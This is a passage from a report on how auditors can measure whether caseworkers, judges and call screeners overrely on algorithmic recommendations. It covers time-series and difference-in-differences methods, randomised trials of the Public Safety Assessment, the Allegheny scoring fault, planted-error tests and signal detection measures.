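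This is stronger evidence of overreliance than a low catch rate alone, because the old decisions show that caseworkers could recognise most of these errors when they worked from the file. But the south office makes more correct decisions than it did before, so a manager who tracks only accuracy would consider the tool a success. Accuracy would rise further, to 90%, if caseworkers accepted every recommendation.

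The baseline also shows errors that the tool did not cause. Before caseworkers could see the recommendations, their decisions matched 24% of the wrong ones, so they made those mistakes without the tool. Such cases still count as missed errors after the launch, but withdrawing the tool would not prevent them.

Measuring the split takes far more cases than measuring the overall rise. A sample of 500 contains only about 50 wrong recommendations, so the north office's rise from 24% to 39% would have a confidence interval from about −3 to 33 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the panel needs about 150 wrong recommendations from each period, which means reviewing 1,500 cases per period if the tool is wrong 10% of the time. Researchers studying call screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could make a similar split more easily because the county's child welfare tool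 had shown staff some miscalculated scores.

### Following agreement month by month

Comparing one year with the next can mislead if agreement was already rising before the launch. An interrupted time series deals with this by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far the later months depart from it. The usual model is:

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D

Y is the agreement rate in month t, with months counted from the start of the data, and T is the launch month. D is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, so the last two terms apply only once officers have the tool. The auditor estimates the four coefficients from the monthly figures by regression.

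| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Agreement at the start of the data | 75% |
| b1 | Monthly change before the launch | +0.25 points |
| b2 | Jump at the launch | +15 points |
| b3 | Change in the monthly trend after the launch | −0.5 points |

If the tool launches in month 12, the old trend predicts 78% agreement for that month, and the jump raises it to 93%. By month 24, the model predicts 90%, compared with 81% under the old trend. The tool's effect in month t is b2 + b3·(t − T), which falls from 15 points at launch to 9 in month 24. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would see a small drop from 93% to 90% and might not realise that two-fifths of the effect had disappeared.

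A jump means that officers changed their decisions as soon as the tool arrived, perhaps because managers told them to follow it. If b3 is positive, agreement grows faster than it did before. Automation complacency could explain this, although officers who find that a tool is usually right also have good reason to follow it more often. If b3 is negative after a jump, the initial increase fades. Officers may be slipping back into old habits, or they may have learned where the tool makes mistakes.

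Fitting the model separately to right and wrong recommendations helps distinguish these explanations. If agreement declines only for wrong recommendations, officers are getting better at spotting errors. If it declines equally for both, they are probably paying less attention to the tool.

The auditor needs at least a year of data from before the launch, and preferably two, to separate a seasonal pattern from a trend. Figures from neighbouring months tend to be similar, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, so the calculation should allow for this correlation. The model also fits straight lines, so an effect that halves in six months and then holds steady will look like a slow, continuous decline unless somebody plots the monthly figures.

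### Kentucky's bail judges

Much of the best evidence from these methods comes from courts rather than frontline work. But a judge setting bail does a similar job to a custody officer with a risk level on the screen, and often has very little time to do it.

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than one million criminal cases to study what changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the tool became mandatory, and rose more for those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

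In the model's terms, this is a jump of 13 points followed by a fade. The loss of more than 6.5 points over about four and a half years averages more than a tenth of a point a month. The Intercept describes the effect as wearing off quickly, so the decline was probably steeper than this average at first. Stevenson also found that the number of people who actually got out of jail increased much less than the number released without bail. An auditor should therefore be clear whether a study measures what the official decided or what happened to the person.

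The Kentucky figures measure release rather than agreement, but for many defendants the two are closely related. According to a study by Albright, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the reform set a recommended default based on the risk score. A fall in releases among low-risk defendants therefore means that judges departed from the default more often. Albright also found that judges replaced the default with harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones. A statewide average hides that difference, so an auditor should calculate the jump and the fade separately for each group.

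The default also makes it hard to attribute the jump to the tool. Judges may have released more people because they concluded from a score that the risk was low, or because the law now required release unless they had a reason to refuse it. Only the first would be reliance on the tool's assessment.

The tool's effect faded, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming complacent. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia's sentencing courts, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat this decline as a reason to worry less about automation bias.

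A decline in the tool's average influence is some reassurance, but overreliance can continue in part of the caseload. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A judge who stopped following the tool for young defendants but accepted its output for everyone else without reading the file would also appear to use it less. Neither study's main result includes a count of the wrong recommendations that were accepted.

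### Comparison offices and score thresholds

Kentucky's law applied to the whole state, so researchers had no unaffected Kentucky courts for comparison. An organisation that introduces a tool in stages can compare its offices using a method called difference-in-differences. The auditor measures the change in an office that got the tool and subtracts the change over the same period in an office that did not.

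The auditor compares the office where agreement rose from 78% to 93% with a neighbouring office that doesn't have the tool. The auditor computes recommendations for the second office that nobody there sees, and finds that agreement rose from 77% to 83%, perhaps because both offices had sent their staff on the same training course. The estimated effect of the tool is (93 − 78) − (83 − 77), or 9 percentage points.

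The method assumes that agreement in the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The auditor can't check this directly, but can check whether agreement followed similar trends in both offices in the months before the tool arrived. If agreement was already rising faster in the office with the tool, the estimate is too high. Staff who transfer between offices can bring habits learned from the tool, which makes the estimate too low. With only one pair of offices, a new manager in either could account for the entire difference, so comparing several pairs is much better.

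An auditor can also compare cases within a single office if the tool turns a score into a recommendation at a fixed threshold. Suppose the tool recommends an investigation at 50 points or more. Claimants with 49 and 50 points are nearly alike, so caseworkers who judged the files for themselves would investigate them at nearly the same rate. If they investigate 30% of those with 49 points and 62% of those with 50, the recommendation raised the investigation rate by about 32 percentage points.

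Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that release rates among bail judges in a large American city fell sharply at the score where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detain. The judges also often overrode the tool for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. Frequent overrides therefore do not prove that a recommendation has little influence on the cases in between.

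Responding to the threshold by following the recommendation can be reasonable when the evidence is finely balanced, since neither option may be clearly wrong. A threshold comparison also does not detect the most serious errors, such as a score of 90 for somebody whose recorded income has a misplaced decimal point.

Two things can spoil the comparison. If a score of 50 also triggers a supervisor's review, the auditor can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the review. Officers who know the threshold may also move cases across it, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers tried to do. The group just below 50 would then include people whom officers had moved there, so it would no longer resemble the group just above.

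### The randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties by showing the recommendation in some cases and withholding it in others during the same period. Several such trials have tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight facts about a person's criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a bail recommendation.

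*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which the researchers believed was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in randomly selected bail hearings. In both groups, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without a deposit. The researchers could compute the PSA's recommendation for every case, so the hearings where the judge did not receive it provided a baseline from the same court and period.

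Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Agreement when it was "signature bond" | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when it was "cash bail" | 43.3% | 51.6% |
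| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). Without the control group, an auditor might have attributed far more of the 75.5% agreement to the tool. The two figures are easy to confuse. The review *Man and Machine* reports that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time when they could see it, but in the trial's own table, 70% is the agreement rate when they could not.

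The PSA changed which defendants got cash bail, but the judge set it in about a quarter of cases with or without the tool. An auditor comparing bail rates, as in Kentucky, would have wrongly concluded that the tool had no influence.

To see whether these changes improved or worsened decisions, the researchers looked at two kinds of error. A false positive was cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative was a signature bond for someone who did cause trouble. They could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation let them calculate the difference in errors.

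Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. The judge releases 560 of the people who would behave well on a signature bond with the PSA, and 540 without it. The judge therefore sets cash bail for 20 fewer of them with the PSA, whether the unknown number is 700 or 800. Setting cash bail for someone who would behave well is a false positive, so we can calculate the difference in false positives between the groups without knowing either total.

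Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. In cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, they also found no significant change in the judge's ability to correctly reject it.

This is evidence against widespread overreliance in that courtroom. The PSA on its own would have produced more false positives than the judge did, so a judge who deferred to it heavily would have set unnecessary cash bail more often. But the tool changed only a few percent of decisions, and a small number of harmful changes could easily go unnoticed among helpful ones. The researchers also used interim data from around 40% of the trial's cases and presented the results as an illustration of their method.

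A larger trial in Utah had a similar effect on agreement, though the baseline was very different. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from four counties. Its figures imply that judges agreed with the recommendation in about 42% of cases without the PSA and 48% with it.

The PSA was harsher than the judge in Dane County but more lenient than judges in Utah, where most disagreements came from judges setting cash bail when the PSA recommended release without it. Utah judges followed these release recommendations about 20% of the time without seeing them and 28% of the time when they saw them. The PSA had about as much influence in Utah, where the overall acceptance rate was 48%, as in Dane County, where it was 75.5%. The two courts differed mainly in how often judges would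 have agreed with the PSA without seeing it. On its own, the 48% rate would suggest to most auditors that judges were acting with plenty of independence.

Judges in such trials may also apply what they learn from the tool to cases where they can't see it. For example, a judge who notices that the PSA always counts previous missed court dates as a sign of risk may start doing the same in control cases. The control group would then no longer represent unaided decisions, and the trial would understate the tool's influence. Assigning whole offices or separate teams to each condition reduces this problem but requires more cases.

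Some organisations won't want to withhold a recommendation, for instance if it might warn of violence. Lee and colleagues tested a different design in college admissions, where staff saw a score predicting each applicant's chance of admission. They built two similarly accurate models and, for each of 19,545 applications, randomly chose which model's score to display. For more than 70% of applicants, the two models' scores fell in different tenths of the scale, so chance often decided whether staff saw a higher or lower score. Showing staff a higher score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission.

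A benefits office could do the same whenever its supplier delivers a new version of a tool that performs about as well as the old one. When one version recommends "stop payment" and the other "continue payment", at most one can be right. If caseworkers tend to follow whichever recommendation they see, they must be accepting many wrong ones. The office could learn this without knowingly giving anyone a wrong recommendation.

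### When the old decisions are a poor yardstick

Without a trial, the comparison becomes less reliable the more the two periods differ in other ways. Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending on average (cited in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). They rated the strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

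A changed mix of cases is the easiest problem to correct. Suppose simple cases rose from 60% to 80% of the office's renewals because complicated cases now go to a specialist team.

| | Simple cases | Complicated cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Agreement after | 96% | 81% | 93% |

With the old mix, agreement after the launch would have been 0.60 × 96% + 0.40 × 81%, or 90%. The tool therefore accounts for a rise of at most 12 points, and the other three come from the change in the caseload. This correction works only for differences the office has recorded, so the auditor may never notice if, for example, simple cases have also become simpler.

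Events at the time of the launch are harder to deal with, because a new law, a hiring freeze or a public scandal can change decisions by itself. Isaac describes an interrupted time series study by Desmond and colleagues, which estimated that 911 calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell by 22,200 after police officers beat Frank Jude. If the police had introduced a tool for ranking emergency calls in the same month, an auditor making a simple before-and-after comparison might have attributed the resulting change in police work to the tool. A comparison office helps only if the event affected both offices equally. The auditor should list every change in law, staffing and instructions around the launch date before looking at the results.

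The old decisions may also have been bad. If caseworkers used to stop payments too readily and the tool does not, a rise in agreement with it is an improvement. Mistakes that officers and the tool share are harder to see. If both wrongly treat a change of address as a sign of fraud, for example, agreement is high from the start and the launch doesn't change it. The panel should therefore judge the old decisions as well as the recommendations. It should see cases from both periods in random order with the dates removed, so that reviewers can't tell which ones were decided with the tool.

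Shared mistakes are especially likely if the supplier trained the tool on the organisation's own past decisions. The admissions models that Lee and colleagues studied, for example, were trained on past admissions data. Some of the agreement between tool and staff then comes from the training, and agreement will be highest for the cases used in it. If a tool matches staff decisions in 90% of its training cases, 78% of other old cases and 93% of cases after it arrives, an auditor who compares against the training cases will find a rise of 3 points instead of 15 and greatly underestimate the tool's influence. The supplier should identify the training cases so that the auditor can leave them out.

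A baseline can also become outdated as staff lose practice. Suppose caseworkers decided 83% of cases correctly before the launch. Four years later, they get 86% right with the tool but only 74% in a random set of cases where the office withholds the recommendation. The tool adds 3 points compared with the old decisions and 12 compared with today's unaided ones. The 12-point figure overstates the tool's benefit if the tool itself caused the loss of skill by leaving caseworkers with less practice.

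An auditor needs old cases to measure how well officers decided before they had the tool, and current cases with the recommendation withheld to measure how well they decide without it now. Recruits who have never worked without the tool have no earlier decisions to examine, so they can only be tested by withholding recommendations. An office should therefore keep doing this in a small random share of cases where it would put nobody at risk.

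## Testing officers against recommendations known to be wrong

An office that withholds the recommendation in some cases learns how well its staff decide alone. To learn what they do when the tool is wrong, it has to find wrong recommendations and measure the share that staff reject (the catch rate). A low catch rate is the most direct evidence of overreliance, because low overall rejection rates, short review times and rising agreement can also occur when the tool is right.

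The hard part is finding the wrong recommendations. If a tool errs in 2% of cases, a panel has to review 1,500 files to find 30 errors, and a panel that wrongly marks 5% of the correct recommendations as errors will record more false errors than real ones. Sometimes the organisation can instead use wrong outputs from a past software fault, if somebody has since worked out what they should have been. Otherwise, it can plant wrong recommendations itself.

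### A faulty score in Allegheny County

A well-documented fault occurred at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to screen them in, which means sending them for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave the workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each call from 1 to 20.

The tool contains two statistical models. One estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that somebody will call about the child again. The software converts each estimate to the 20-point scale and displays the highest score for any child on the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Workers can still turn away a flagged call if a supervisor approves.

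Some time after the launch, the county discovered that queries to its live databases were wrongly returning zeros, so the model could score a family with a long record as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether workers noticed. They recalculated the scores from the county's records and compared them with the scores workers had seen up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make on those.

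Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later extended the analysis in a paper with the same main title. Their counts for the 10,946 calls after the launch show how the fault affected the flags.

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score required a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not require a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault removed far more flags than it added. Of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag, 69% appeared without one. The displayed number was too low in 53% of all calls and too high in 24%, though usually not by much. In 223 calls, the number was right but the flag was missing. This can happen because the number comes from whichever model gives the higher score, while the flag depends only on the placement model.

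Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. Workers who followed the displayed score would have screened in both groups at the same rate. When a call should have had a flag, workers screened it in at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

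Workers did less well when a call was wrongly flagged. They screened in 57% of these calls, compared with 66% of all flagged calls. If the 57% comes from about 41 calls, the number in the extended analysis, its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 71%. That range includes 66%, so workers may have been no better than chance at telling wrong flags from right ones.

The extended analysis used a regression to control for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. The estimated odds of screening in a wrongly flagged call were about 2.4 times the odds for a comparable call without a flag. The p-value was 0.02, which misses the strict threshold of 0.01 that Fogliato and colleagues chose. When workers did screen in a wrongly flagged call, the county was less likely to offer the family services or reopen an old case than after similar calls. The researchers treat this as a hint of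 automation bias, and 41 calls are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

### Why another office might do worse

Workers rejected 43% of the wrong flags, but this only roughly measures how often they caught the software's errors. A flag was wrong if the repaired software would not have shown it, but a call without a flag can still need an investigation. After the launch, workers screened in 49% of the calls that did not require a flag, so they were probably right to accept some of the wrongly flagged calls too.

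The fault also did not affect families at random. A false zero can change a family's score only if the correct value is not zero, so families with a record were more likely to be affected. Calls about them may also have sounded more serious. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the errors from other facts about the cases considerably better than chance. They also found that, among investigated calls, those with scores that were too low led to services more often than comparable calls with correct scores.

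So some of the apparent error detection may just be workers responding to more serious allegations. Even then, they were using information besides the score, so the study is good evidence that they did not follow the tool blindly, but much weaker evidence that they noticed particular mistakes.

A smaller problem is that some of the mismatches were not mistakes on the day of the call. For example, the person the records name as the perpetrator can change as a case develops, and the recalculation then uses information the worker never had. The researchers thought such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

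Several features of the hotline probably helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's data system, where the correct history was still available. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. The screen showed a score without an explanation, so they had no summary to read instead of the records. A benefits office where caseworkers see only the tool's summary of a file lacks most of these advantages. Allegheny may also lose one of them as it hires people who have never worked without the score.

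The direction of an error can also matter. Both papers cite research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence the guidelines recommended. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. In Allegheny, workers did better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. An average catch rate would hide both patterns, so auditors should report errors in each direction separately.

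De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults like this are common and that organisations rarely disclose them. An office that has repaired such a fault should therefore treat the affected cases as audit data. It needs the decision log to establish what each officer saw, and it needs to rerun those cases through the repaired tool to establish what the officer should have seen.

### Planting errors on purpose

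An organisation that wants to test its officers can't wait for a suitable fault to occur by chance. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposed recurring "mystery shopping", a term from retail, where companies send in pretend customers to check on service. The organisation would deliberately introduce misleading data or output and check whether the officer detects the error and disagrees.

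Testers can pair a wrong recommendation with a correct file, so that the officer can catch the error by reading the file. If they alter the file instead, the officer has to notice odd evidence, such as a payslip dated two years after the company closed. The first method is closer to testing for overreliance as defined in this report, and testers can more easily be sure that the officer had the information needed to spot the error.

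The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) now gives the EU's own institutions similar advice. It includes regular "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. Under the checklist, organisations should run these tests only if they can avoid affecting individuals or harming the operators' performance. It also lists the error detection rate as an example of an indicator to report to management. The checklist is a self-assessment tool rather than a compliance test.

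Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. Nearly all the bags they X-ray are harmless. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag at unpredictable intervals, and the screener is supposed to mark it as a threat. The screener then sees a message that the item was fictional, or that they missed one, and checks the real bag again. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for keeping people attentive to automated decisions.

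Authorities generally treat the detection rates from these systems as sensitive, so most of the public figures come from elsewhere. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a detection rate of 4% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 12%). The investigators knew the checkpoints' weaknesses and tested the whole process, including body scanners and hand searches, so the result is a poor guide to how many projected images a screener would spot. But it does show how badly a safeguard can perform even when the people running it have every reason to take it seriously.

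### Frequency, realism and difficulty

Laboratory research on visual search is useful for designing tests because it shows that people search less thoroughly when they seldom find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

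Planted errors make errors more common, so they can improve the behaviour an auditor is trying to measure. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and the organisation plants errors in another 5%, officers meet six times as many errors as usual. Their catch rate may be high during the tests and fall when the tests stop. Airports accept this effect because they mainly want alert screeners. An auditor who wants to know how officers normally behave should plant few errors, perhaps one in a hundred cases, and spread them over the year.

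Feedback has a similar effect. According to the EDPS, research has shown that direct exposure to system failures during training can reduce automation bias. An officer who learns that they missed a planted error will probably be more careful afterwards. An organisation can use this feedback for training, but it should report the results from before the first feedback separately.

A planted error should also look like the tool's real errors, unlike the absurd sentences in Axon's Draft One, so the best source is a list of errors the tool has made. The test should show each error on the usual screen, with any explanation the tool normally gives. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A test that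 leaves out the explanation may therefore overstate how well officers catch errors.

Before using a test case, the auditor should give the file, without any recommendation, to several experienced colleagues. If nine out of ten decide it correctly, the error is recognisable, and an officer who accepts it has overrelied on the tool. If only four do, the case is hard. This check takes an afternoon and prevents most arguments about whether the test was fair.

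A test's result can depend more on its mix of easy and hard errors than on the officers taking it. Caseworkers might catch 90% of typing errors but only 40% of errors caused by a missing document. A test with equal numbers of each would show a catch rate of 65%. If 80% of the tool's real errors come from missing documents and the rest from typing, the catch rate in ordinary work would be 50% (0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 40%). The auditor should publish the rate for each kind of error and weight the total by how often each kind occurs in ordinary work.

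Tests can also reveal whether officers check some people's cases less carefully than others'. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to a consultation draft, reports that respondents raised the problem of selective automation bias, in which someone follows the algorithm for one group of people but relies on their own insight for another. An auditor could plant the same error in two files that differ only in the person's name or neighbourhood, and randomly assign them to different officers. If 70% of officers catch the error in one version and 45% in the other, they are probably less willing to question the tool about the second group.

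### Withdrawing the error before it does harm

Planting an error is harder to justify in a live case than in an invented one. Lee and colleagues randomised between two equally good admissions models. They explain that systematically showing reviewers a less favourable score for some applicants would be ethically impermissible, because it would knowingly disadvantage those applicants. The same objection applies to falsely telling a caseworker that a real mother's claim looks fraudulent.

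Using invented cases or old, closed ones avoids most of this problem. The auditor mixes them into the officer's normal queue, each with a hidden marker that lets the software stop the officer's decision from leaving the system and triggering a payment, letter or entry in another agency's database. The auditor should first run a few from start to finish with a colleague who knows they are tests. It is also worth checking the live data overnight for test records, because an invented fraud suspect could later turn up in search results.

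If an organisation does use live cases, it should reveal the error as soon as the officer submits a decision and before the decision takes effect. A colleague who never saw the wrong recommendation should then make the real decision, because it may still influence the officer. A caseworker who has just spent ten minutes looking for fraud, for example, may continue to see it. Where even a few minutes' delay could be dangerous, as with a child at risk or an emergency call, the organisation should use only invented cases.

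Street policing leaves less time to withdraw a false alert. Testers could send a facial recognition team's control room a false match between two similar faces, then reveal the test before anyone radios a colleague. The same alert should never go to officers' handheld devices, because in the London trials officers on the street sometimes stopped people while the control room was still deliberating. To test those officers, a force could ask volunteers who have agreed to be stopped to walk past the camera, then send an alert that wrongly matches one of them to a watchlist photograph.

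### When officers learn to spot the tests

Officers will quickly spot the test cases if every invented claimant has a round income and no telephone number, and they may warn each other. A catch rate of 95% then shows mainly that the tests are easy to recognise.

To check whether staff can tell invented cases from real ones, the auditor can give them ten invented files and ten real closed ones and ask which are which. If they get about half right, the invented files are convincing enough. The auditor can also plant invented cases with correct recommendations and use the decision log to compare how many documents officers open in these and in similar real cases. If officers open the payslip in 95% of the invented cases but only 60% of the real ones, they have probably realised that they are being watched.

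It helps to use each test only once in a team and to compare the first officers who receive a particular type of error with those who receive it a month later. The auditor should also compare how often officers catch planted errors with how often they catch real errors that a panel finds. If officers catch 80% of the planted errors and 35% of real ones of similar difficulty, 35% is the better estimate of their ordinary performance.

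Hiding the whole programme from staff would conflict with the employer's duty to tell them about monitoring. The employer can tell officers that tests take place without saying when. It should also tell them what happens if they fail to spot a wrong recommendation. The EDPS recommends that failures lead to a systemic review rather than scapegoating. For instance, if twelve of twenty caseworkers accept the same wrong income figure, the payslip may not be visible on their screens.

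### How many planted errors are enough

Small tests can look much more convincing than they are. If officers catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. To see why, let m be the chance of missing any one error. The chance of catching n errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

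For 30 errors this gives 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If officers miss one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. A miss rate of 10% may be acceptable for small corrections to a benefit, but it would be alarming for a tool that assesses the risk of violence.

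An office that receives 4,000 recommendations a year and plants one error per hundred cases gets only 40 tests a year, or two for each of its twenty caseworkers. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the office catches errors, but it shows almost nothing about any individual. An auditor comparing two offices needs about 80 planted errors in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one catches 80% of errors and the other catches 60%.

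The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which they aren't if a few people take most of them. Suppose two of the twenty caseworkers never check anything and the other eighteen catch every error. An auditor who picks five caseworkers at random and gives each of them six tests has a 55% chance of missing both of the careless ones. The office would then get a perfect score on 30 tests while accepting about a tenth of the tool's errors. Spreading the tests across all the staff is much better than giving many tests to a few people.

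### Separating skill from willingness to reject

A test should also include right recommendations, so that the auditor can set the false rejection rate beside the catch rate. Signal detection theory combines the two into one measure of how well the officer tells wrong recommendations from right ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. A d′ of 0 means the officer rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often.

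The matching measure of the officer's general willingness to reject is the criterion, c:

c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate))

A positive c means the officer is reluctant to reject recommendations, and a negative c means they reject them readily. Both measures assume that each case gives the officer some suspicion, which is higher on average when the recommendation is wrong, and that the officer rejects the recommendation when suspicion passes a threshold. In this model, d′ measures how far apart the average suspicion is for right and wrong recommendations, and c measures where the officer sets the threshold.

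Officers A and B, who both rejected 8% of recommendations, come out very differently. The table adds Officer E, who distrusts the tool.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 60% | 2.2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Officer B | 8% | 8% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Officer E | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | −0.8 |

For A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2.2%) is −2.01, so d′ is 2.26. B's two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. E catches the most errors by rejecting most of the tool's recommendations, but distinguishes correct recommendations from wrong ones less well than A does.

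The distinction helps an organisation choose a remedy. If it tells B to be more sceptical, B may start rejecting 30% of all recommendations, right or wrong. B would then catch nearly four times as many wrong ones, but d′ would still be 0 and the decisions would get worse. B has to start reading the files. A can already tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so A's manager could reasonably ask for a lower threshold if missed errors do serious harm. With the same d′, A could catch 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations instead of 60, but would also reject about 70 right ones instead of 20. That would be worthwhile if a missed error does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false rejection.

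Allegheny's workers rejected 43% of the wrong flags and roughly 34% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. If there were about 41 wrong flags, the uncertainty in the 43% figure alone means d′ could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. But turning away a correctly flagged call can be a good decision, so this d′ measures how closely workers' rejections tracked the fault, not how good their decisions were.

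Neither measure can be calculated when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases for both rates. An officer who catches 30 out of 30 errors then has a catch rate of 30.5 out of 31, or 98.4%. With so few cases, d′ depends noticeably on the correction, so the auditor should publish the raw counts too.

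In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, a theoretical article that reports no new tests, Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue for using signal detection theory to study human oversight. They group the possible influences on error detection into features of the task, the system and the person, and ask whether each affects sensitivity, which is the ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs, or the tendency to report an error. Time pressure, for example, might make an officer worse at noticing errors, or it might make them less willing to report the errors they notice. Measuring only the catch rate doesn't show which of these has happened.

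They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which is harder because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. A recommendation can be unfair by one standard and acceptable by another, so the same officer can have two different values of d′. Some unfairness appears only across many cases. A caseworker who sees one fraud flag at a time may be unable to tell that the tool flags one neighbourhood twice as often as another, and it would be wrong to count accepting those flags as overreliance.

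### Whether people step in where the tool is least accurate

People who can correct a tool's recommendations do not necessarily correct the least accurate ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 participants made predictions and could choose to rely on an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and more often when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the option to adjust made the final predictions worse overall.

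Lee and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to doubt that human oversight works, and contrast it with Allegheny, where workers were less likely to follow incorrect scores. The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. Allegheny's workers were trained and could check the score against a telephone call and a database. Online participants have much less information, and their decisions don't affect a real family.

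Professionals don't always do better. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals working on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Experience in choosing job candidates doesn't necessarily help someone recognise a biased ranking.

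An auditor can look for the same weakness by planting errors of different sizes. If a tool overstates a claimant's monthly income by 50 euros, a caseworker might reasonably miss the error or decide that it doesn't matter. An error of 1,500 euros should be much easier to catch. If caseworkers catch large errors no more often than small ones, that suggests they aren't comparing the figure with the payslip.

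The type of file matters as well as the size of the error, because a tool's worst errors often occur in unusual cases. If a claimant has three part-time jobs and income from abroad, the software may get the case wrong, and the caseworker may be confused too and so more tempted to accept its recommendation. If the auditor plants errors only in ordinary files, the catch rate will look too high. The auditor should therefore plant some in the kinds of files where the tool has gone wrong before, even though convincing test cases of this kind take longer to write.

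## Whether rejected recommendations led to better decisions

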